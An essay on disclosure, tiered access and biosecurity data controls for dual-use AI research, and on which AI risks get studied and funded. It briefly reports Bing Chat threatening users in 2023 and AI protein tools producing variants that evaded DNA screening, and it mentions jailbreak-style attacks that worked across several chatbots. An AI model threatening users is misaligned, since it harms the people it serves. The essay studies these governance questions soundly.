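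The critics also used ideas from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious person could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed one of them, who compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that researchers often give a vendor to fix a software flaw. But while OpenAI could use its delay to study misuse and let others prepare, it could not fix readers' tendency to believe fluent text.

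A team at the University of Washington built a model, Grover, specifically to write fake news. The team argued that an attacker could easily build one anyway, and that Grover was good at detecting its own output. This ability was useful but limited, because Grover articles selected for having passed the detector were harder to detect until the team retrained it on many of them.

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) identified three points on which the two sides disagreed: how much harm misuse and secrecy would each do, whether holding research back would work, and whether much more dangerous systems were coming soon. Secrecy can do harm by concentrating power in a few rich laboratories. In hindsight, the third point matters most in judging OpenAI's decision to delay releasing GPT-2. The model turned out to be fairly harmless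 and is weak by today's standards, so the delay probably prevented little harm. But it gave the field some practice at handling a risky release before models became far more capable.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also observed that AI researchers already published selectively, often for commercial or practical reasons, and seldom released everything needed to repeat their work. A company can therefore cite safety as its reason for withholding work that it would have withheld anyway. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures and independent institutions to make such claims believable.

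### Conference rules and flaw reports

Conferences now ask authors about these risks but leave most of the decisions to them. NeurIPS uses a checklist to ask authors whether they have described safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, and they may answer no if they give a reason. The leading security conferences expect a paper about a flaw to explain how its authors told the affected companies. These rules have little effect on a preprint that is already online.

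Reporting a flaw is also harder when it affects many companies. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found attacks that worked on several companies' chatbots and told the companies before publishing. A company could block the examples in the paper, but Zou and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness. When a flaw may have no complete fix, a 90-day deadline mostly gives companies time to reduce the damage.

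*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for general-purpose AI. It had three parts:

- a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules of conduct for the people who look for them
- disclosure programmes at AI companies that accept a wide range of flaws and protect honest researchers from legal action
- a shared system for passing each report to everyone it affects, since the same flaw may exist in several companies' models

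Researchers need the legal protection because a company's terms of use may forbid the testing that would reveal a flaw, and researchers who fear losing an account or being sued may not report what they find. The proposal covers ordinary failures as well as attacks, so a pharmacist could report a chatbot that gives dangerous advice about a painkiller. Deciding what counts as fixed would be difficult, because a model may stop giving the reported answer but still give a similar one when the question is worded differently.

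### The Paraphrase Project

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project applied coordinated disclosure to biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen the orders for dangerous sequences. In computer-based tests, the project found that AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that this software failed to flag.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, writes in *When AI Meets Biology* that the work began in late 2023 as a case study for a workshop. The team treated the result as a "zero-day", the security term for a flaw that a system's owners have had no time to fix. It worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and officials to develop tests and fixes, and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the fixes. *Science* published the paper in October 2025.

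The flaw was in screening software, which its makers could update, so Kaufman's point that biology has no vendor did not apply here. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page lists contributors from the DNA companies Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, so people who could use the repairs helped develop them. The project is good evidence that coordinated disclosure can work for the software and companies that protect us from biological misuse, but no evidence that it would work for a new way of making a virus more harmful. The repairs also help only when an order goes to a company that screens, and screening has been largely voluntary. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who asked American lawmakers to make it compulsory.

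The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted full publication so that other scientists could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted to hold details back. The team settled on tiered access, which means releasing the harmless parts of a study to everyone and the hazardous parts only to vetted applicants.

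A non-profit called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) manages the restricted material. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant work. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality before they receive anything.

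IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and vetting permanently. Horvitz believes this arrangement was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for handling an information hazard. The advisory board had wanted roughly the same thing for the bird flu papers in 2011. The Paraphrase team had about two years to build the arrangement, whereas the journals in the bird flu dispute had a few months.

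### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Some developers try to prevent misuse earlier, by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) collect evidence that this makes models less capable in the excluded areas. ESM3, the protein design model, did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses after its developers excluded viral proteins. Evo 2, one of the models behind the AI-designed bacteriophages, was not trained on the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes plants and animals), and it did poorly on tests about viruses that infect humans.

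A developer's decision to exclude data from training may fail if other people can download both the model and the data. Some of the same researchers gave Evo 2 further training on human viruses, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. They didn't make any viruses, so the result doesn't show that the model can help build a dangerous one.

Developers also have little guidance about what to exclude. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University who co-wrote the paper, told Axios that some were making their "best guess" (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*). She wants legitimate researchers to have the data but says people shouldn't post it where nobody can track who downloads it.

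### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose to control the most sensitive data, no matter who is training the model. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels.

| Level | Data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Genomes and proteins of viruses that infect plants, animals or people | Managed access, with a record of who used the data |
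| 2 | How animal viruses with pandemic potential behave, such as which species they infect | Proof of identity |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people behave, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Variants of potential human pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work inside a "trusted research environment". They would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. The idea comes from medicine, where OpenSAFELY in England and similar systems already let researchers study patients' records without taking copies. Medical researchers developed these controls to protect privacy rather than to prevent weapons, and used them for smaller computing jobs than training a large AI model.

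Bloomfield and colleagues want a new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, to write the rules. Unlike most American policies on dangerous research, the rules would cover private companies. They criticise earlier policies for asking scientists whether a result was "reasonably anticipated", a phrase two committees could interpret differently, but their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 also use it. They accept that the board would have to turn these definitions into specific lists of viruses, types of data and quantities.

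The proposal covers only new data, so the viral genomes already online would stay there. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the most dangerous abilities to depend on measurements of what viruses do, which are scarce and expensive to produce. If they are right, restricting new measurements could still make a large difference. But they acknowledge, citing the bacteriophage work, that some models predict how well a virus will function from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences that anyone can download, the proposal would need revision. This is still unclear, because researchers have tested only a few models with and without particular kinds of data.

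### Managed access to the models

Other proposals would control the models instead of the data. One is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework gives each tool a risk level based on how useful it would be for causing harm. The checks on a user depend on that level and on whether the user wants to download the tool or use it through an API, which lets people send requests to a model on its owner's computers.

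| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Such users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Such users with a specific project that requires it | Such users with a reason to need it |

A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact might be at level 1. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and checked against new experiments on what variants of those pathogens do, might be at level 4. Registering for a level 2 download could require only an institutional email address. For level 3, staff might hold a video call with the applicant and look for their publications, and for level 4 they would also check the project's funding or contact one of the applicant's colleagues. Companies that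 make DNA already use similar checks on customers.

Carter and Butchello argue that an API can widen access as well as limit it, because a laboratory without powerful computers or programmers could use a model it could not run itself. The owner can also watch for unusual requests and change the safeguards later. Those advantages disappear if somebody copies the full model to a public website, so Carter and Butchello recommend licences for the two higher levels that forbid users to pass the model on. Such a licence may deter a university from sharing the model but is unlikely to stop a person planning an attack.

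NTI plans to define the risk levels more precisely and to help build a platform that demonstrates managed access. Until then, developers using the framework have to assess dangers that many of them are not trained to recognise. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that laboratories with few staff may struggle to maintain even the simpler checks.

### The case for keeping biology open

Most of these proposals would leave most biological data and tools open. Some biologists still doubt that the restrictions would do more good than harm. *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, from Rosetta Commons, summarises many scientists' argument that software that could help design a toxin also helps to design antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments, and that it helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker still has to turn the design into a working toxin, which is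 the hardest part. Restrictions could do the most harm in poorer countries, where scientists rely on free software to study local diseases.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on the tool, as Shevlane and Dafoe's questions suggest. A program that designs antibodies mostly helps people who treat disease, while a model that predicts which changes make a virus spread could help either side. Because the laboratory work is difficult, probably few people could misuse either one. But those few would include trained scientists who can use a new design tool but couldn't have developed it themselves.

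Carter and Butchello's interviewees also raised concerns about applicants from poorer institutions, because legitimacy checks tend to favour people at famous universities, who have recognisable email addresses and long publication lists. One interviewee wanted a person, not an automatic system, to judge applications, so that a scientist at a small new institute could explain their work. Human review would be fairer, but slower and more expensive.

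Universities' incentives discourage managed access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, notes that these committees took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement, and that most would give no credit for a carefully restricted release. A young scientist who follows NTI's advice would therefore take on the cost of running a service and get less recognition for the model. Funders could change this by paying for the service and counting it as a research output.

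Delay could also be deadly in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how the virus entered human cells, and vaccine companies were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have fallen into level 3 or 4. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), the version of the proposal published in *Science*, would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020 such a panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the disease was. An automatic exemption for any newly discovered human virus would be faster, but it would release the data when scientists knew least about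 the danger.

Restricted access gives scientists less than full publication would, but it can let them use data that would otherwise stay private or scattered. EBRC (2026), a consortium for engineering biology, argues that controlled access would make it safe to combine federal data now spread across many repositories. Similarly, a hospital that would never post its patients' records online may let approved researchers analyse them on a secure computer.

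### Who gets to check the work

Restricted publication makes it harder to verify a claim of danger. Readers of the *Science* paper can study its published results, but to repeat the restricted parts they must apply to IBBIS. Tessa Alexanian, who contributed to the project, works for IBBIS, so a sceptic would need permission from an organisation connected with the study to test it. The expert committee may judge requests fairly, but a favourable result would be more convincing if a second body with no part in the original work also reviewed them.

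Approved users also promise confidentiality. If one of them found a serious mistake, they might be able to say that the result was wrong but not show why. Other scientists would then have to choose between two teams' claims without seeing the evidence. This problem might be smaller if an independent expert with access to the material could publish a judgement on the dispute.

In medicine, NIH committees vet requests to use people's genetic data, and they can take months to answer. Bloomfield and colleagues report complaints that some decisions seemed arbitrary, or even designed to block research the committee disliked, and that appealing was difficult or impossible. They want any system for pathogen data to have a guaranteed timetable and allow appeals to a neutral body. Microsoft's account of the IBBIS arrangement doesn't mention a guaranteed timetable or an appeals process.

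## Which AI risks are studied and believed

Rules about publication and access apply to existing findings. Standards of evidence could have a larger effect earlier, when researchers decide which risks to study. If so, a field would publish many papers on risks that suit its preferred methods and few on other risks.

### Counting the papers

*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024; updated December 2026), a survey of healthcare AI security, collected more than 4,200 articles on healthcare AI from medical and science journals. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review in computer security.) It then searched ten years of publications in security, AI and medicine for experiments that attacked or defended healthcare AI systems, and found 109. The difference suggests that researchers rarely attack the kinds of system that medical journals describe. It doesn't show that doctors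 study risk more than computer scientists do, because the 4,200 articles cover healthcare AI in general, while the 109 experiments cover only security.

About 39% of the 109 papers concern adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), and about 36% concern diagnosis from images. Only 2% concern models that predict a person's risk of disease. To compare this research with clinical practice, Chang and colleagues surveyed 106 American healthcare workers. About 64% reported AI in electronic health records and 47% in administrative work, but few in medical imaging. Their most common worry was inaccurate results from poor data, which can happen without any attacker.

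The size of the mismatch depends on how one measures clinical use. Only about one in eight respondents was a doctor and just one respondent managed hospital IT, and a nurse may not know what software the radiology department runs. Chang and colleagues report that radiology accounts for 521 of the healthcare AI products the FDA has cleared, or 76%. Research on attacks therefore matches the regulated market fairly well, but not the software most of these respondents see at work.

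Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked at 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with areas they considered high-risk once a system is in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These percentages are of all the papers, including those that only try to make models more capable, so these areas would make up a larger share of safety research. After dividing the credit for joint papers, they counted nine papers on medicine from the companies and 53 from the universities.

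Strauss and colleagues accuse companies of severe neglect, but some of their own figures weaken the charge. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Other researchers had cited the nine company papers on medicine 1,239 times, compared with 880 times for the 53 university papers. They found papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", which would miss some relevant work. A company can also study its own users without publishing the results, so counting papers is a poor way to measure what it knows.

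### Safety and ethics

Machine learning is also divided between AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics researchers mostly study harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs, while safety researchers concentrate on what more capable systems might do. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped the co-authorships in 6,442 papers on the two subjects from 12 conferences, selected using keywords and a language model. It reports that 83.1% of collaborations were between two people from the same side.

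That figure probably exaggerates the divide. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with their own side. These percentages give exactly 83.1% overall if every author is counted as either safety or ethics, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left out the authors who matched both fields or assigned each of them to one side. Another of their measures still shows a gap, but a smaller one. They found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

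Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used an AI model to classify 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, and labeled 95.4% of them as showing "disengagement" from the other field. That category includes any paper that mentions the other field only in passing or not at all, so it doesn't necessarily indicate hostility. A paper on making an image classifier more robust, for example, may have no reason to discuss ethics. The vocabulary of the two sets of papers is better evidence of a divide. Facial recognition and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks almost only in the safety papers.

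Different standards of evidence may explain part of this. Roytburg and Miller say that safety researchers rely on attacks while ethics researchers audit systems in their social setting, and that the two standards hardly overlap. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both groups worry about misleading benchmarks and results that nobody can reproduce. Both examine the same kind of test, ethics researchers to see whether a system is fair and safety researchers to see whether it is robust or open to misuse. Their choice of topic therefore seems to depend at least as much on which harms they consider important as on their standards of evidence.

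### Why some risks attract more papers

AI risks are usually cheaper to study with benchmarks than with human participants. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. One interviewee said a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. The same interviewee described a colleague who ran large studies with people and wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months of work would produce a good result. Another had designed a roughly $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, but had to abandon it after losing a grant.

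The survey asked how much certain obstacles had affected respondents' research with human participants, on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while worries about careers and publication averaged about 1. The researchers apparently avoid such studies more because of the work involved than because conferences won't accept them. Most respondents had attended the same conference on safe and ethical AI, and those who agreed to an interview were probably more interested than most in studying people.

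These answers make it plausible that benchmarks attract papers, but interest in a risk could also come first, since people build benchmarks for risks they already take seriously. SecureBio, for example, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test because it was worried about pandemics. A better study would count the papers on a risk before and after someone published a benchmark for it, and compare the change with the change for similar risks without a benchmark. None of these studies did this.

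Secrecy could also distort the record, though nobody can measure by how much, because unpublished work can't be fully counted. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that some uplift studies stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they suggest that competition was part of the reason. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a case in which the motive was probably embarrassment. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes produced threats against its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong.

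A reader who sees only the gap can't tell which motive produced it. The effect on belief is also hard to predict. A risk will look too small if companies and governments withhold results that show danger, but too large if they withhold tests that found no danger and readers assume the worst.

Good evidence seems to arrive late for risks that need trials or long observation. Østergaard warned about chatbots and delusions in August 2023, and more than three years later psychiatrists still lack a cohort study that measured chatbot use before anyone fell ill. The first study of students asking chatbots about pandemics also dates from 2023, and the first large laboratory trial appeared in February 2026. By contrast, a security team can test a new chatbot for prompt injection on the day of its release. These are only a few cases, and a proper comparison would record the time from first warning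 to first benchmark and first trial for many risks.

Researchers' preferences for certain methods may lengthen the delay. Bo and colleagues asked respondents to rate ways of studying four risks, including loss of skills and human extinction. Those who study AI's social effects rated methods involving people 0.74 points more useful than other methods for serious, current risks. This advantage was 0.33 points smaller for future risks and 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers. Some of this is sensible, because researchers can't interview people about a disaster that hasn't happened. But they can study a future risk with volunteers, as Active Site did.

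### Who pays for the research

Funding is the most obvious influence on what people study, and the hardest to separate from their own convictions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how money from Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, helped bring the field's ideas into the mainstream in 2022. His FTX Future Fund paid for organisations, research and media connected with effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The fund dissolved when his company went bankrupt, but the community carried on. Navaie, summarising the same research, says the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, has a disproportionate influence on policy for its size, and risks having all its members think alike.

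The book chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* finds that philanthropy for extreme AI risks focuses unusually heavily on technical questions, such as how models work internally, and less on social ones. *Building the field of AI safety* reports that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, surveyed several hundred people in it. More than 60% named a specific project to bring people into the field as one of the most important factors in their choice of path.

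That survey could not include people who took part in such a project and then chose another career, so it can't show how many people's minds the projects changed. Some respondents might have ended up in AI safety anyway. Funders also look for people who share their concerns, so a field full of worried researchers could mean that funders created the worry, rewarded it or simply found people who already had it. A partial test would be to compare researchers who lost a promised grant when the Future Fund collapsed with similar researchers who had other funders, and see how many in each group changed topic.

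Companies influence research as employers and as funders. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. Strauss and colleagues say companies neglect some topics because of commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, but they can't test either explanation by counting papers. The strongest evidence that funding affects research is the abandoned $300,000 study, which plainly stopped because it lost a grant, but that is a single case.

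### Who has to prove what

Companies choose research topics in medicine too, but a drug company can't choose to skip the safety trials. Since 1938, American law has required evidence that a new drug is safe before it goes on sale, and since 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it has also required evidence that the drug works. The company normally tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then on a few people, then in larger trials. The FDA reviews the results and keeps the drug off the market if they are inconclusive.

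A company normally doesn't need such approval to release a general-purpose chatbot. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need a regulator to confirm that they have succeeded before release. A chatbot usually stays on sale if the evidence of danger is inconclusive.

The burden of proof matters most when a study is inconclusive, as Active Site's was. Suppose a regulator required companies to show that their models don't double a novice's chance of making a virus. The trial recorded nine successes and could not rule out a doubling, so it would not have cleared the models. If the regulator instead required critics to show that the models raise that chance at all, the trial would not have justified a restriction.

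To meet the stricter rule, a trial would need about 360 people in each group if 6.6% of novices succeeded with or without a model. That would give it an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate, with a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model that did double it. Such a trial would be nearly five times the size of Active Site's and would cover only one kind of harm and one generation of models.

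Drug approval is also easier to define. A company applies to sell a drug for a particular disease, so the regulator knows what to measure. A chatbot can answer questions about almost anything, so a regulator would first have to decide which dangers the company must rule out. Some patients would also lose useful advice while the chatbot awaited approval. A more practical rule might place the burden of proof on companies only for a short list of severe harms. Anthropic's precautions over Claude Opus 4 in 2025 were a voluntary version of such a rule.

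### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

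Bommasani and his colleagues' best argument is that a strict rule aimed at the wrong risk can do harm without preventing any. Lawmakers who misjudge how an attack would happen might restrict a useful model while leaving the attacker's real route open. The group therefore wants governments to look at marginal risk and to strengthen defences that would help with or without AI. For a biological attack, that could mean controlling the sale of materials. A government could introduce such controls without first settling how much a chatbot helps an attacker, because the case for them doesn't depend on the answer.

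Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Researchers measure what is easy to measure, companies disclose what suits them, and nobody has data on a disaster that hasn't happened. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986, and engineers disregarded warnings partly because of that record. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore tend to neglect harms that are unprecedented or hard to measure, however serious.

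Casper and colleagues also separate rules about what a company may do with an AI system from rules about how the company does its work. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind, such as a ban on releasing certain models. But weak evidence is a reason to introduce the second kind sooner, because duties to register a model, let outsiders assess its risks or report serious incidents would produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures.

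Casper and colleagues' paper was a reply to the 2024 article, but the two sides agree more than the paper's title suggests. By July 2025, Bommasani and a slightly larger group were themselves asking governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more, track harms afterwards and protect outside researchers from legal action. They also acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation. The remaining dispute is mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts or forbids something.

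On that question, simple arithmetic helps each side. If a restriction costs *C* and has a probability *p* of preventing a harm of size *H*, it is worth imposing when

*p* × *H* > *C*

When *H* is an epidemic, even a small *p* may be enough to justify a restriction, so it makes little sense to demand the proof a journal expects for a new drug. But nobody can check the value of *p*. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from advanced AI. An official who may pick any value for *p* can justify almost any restriction, or having no restrictions.

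Casper and colleagues are persuasive about reporting duties, but they make the choice look easier than it is. They call the risk of some companies doing unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That may be true of registering a model, but it is less likely to be true of all 15 measures together, especially for a small developer. Their comparison with tobacco is also imperfect. By the mid-1960s, the tobacco industry's defenders were disputing strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas equally good studies don't yet exist for many AI risks.

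They also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument, and the 2025 version lists company ties. Researchers whose funders want stricter rules deserve similar scrutiny.

### Bioweapons and everyday clinical error

Biological weapons and ordinary medical mistakes show how far attention can diverge from the quality of the evidence.

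| | AI-assisted biological attack | Everyday clinical error involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy attention | A central subject of AI companies' safety policies and of international reports | FDA rules for medical software, which usually don't cover general-purpose chatbots |
| Amount of research | Hundreds of papers related to evaluations, but only one large laboratory trial | Thousands of articles on healthcare AI, including dozens of randomised trials |
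| Quality of evidence | Written tests, one inconclusive trial, and forecasts that nobody can check | Some good trials and external validation, but few studies with real patient data and poor records of harm |

The amounts of research aren't strictly comparable, because most articles on healthcare AI are about whether a system works and only some are about whether it hurts anyone. The evidence about clinical error is still clearly better than the evidence about biosecurity. The Michigan team could count the cases of sepsis that Epic's model missed, and Bean and colleagues could test whether chatbots helped people choose the right kind of care. Biosecurity specialists have no comparable record of attacks, and sceptics such as Peppin and colleagues wanted far more evidence about each step.

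AI companies nevertheless write more about weapons. Strauss and colleagues complain that the companies' occasional reports on risk deal almost exclusively with malicious use and overlook harm from ordinary commercial use. This emphasis is partly reasonable. A single epidemic could kill more people than any hospital's errors, and medicine already has regulators, professional bodies and courts to deal with mistakes. If an AI company ignored weapons, nobody else might address the risk.

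But those medical institutions mostly oversee hospitals, doctors and approved devices. They offer much less protection to someone at home who asks a general-purpose chatbot how much of a painkiller to take. Bad medical advice from chatbots could cause as many deaths as the risk that worries biosecurity specialists. Righetti estimated about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year from a future AI system. Bad advice would cause the same number if it killed 15 of every million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users each year.

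The figure of 15 per million is invented, and a fair estimate would subtract the lives saved by good advice. But a rate that low would be hard to detect with current methods. A trial the size of Bean's would have about a 2% chance of including at least one such death in a year. A register would do better only if someone linked each death to a conversation and reported it.
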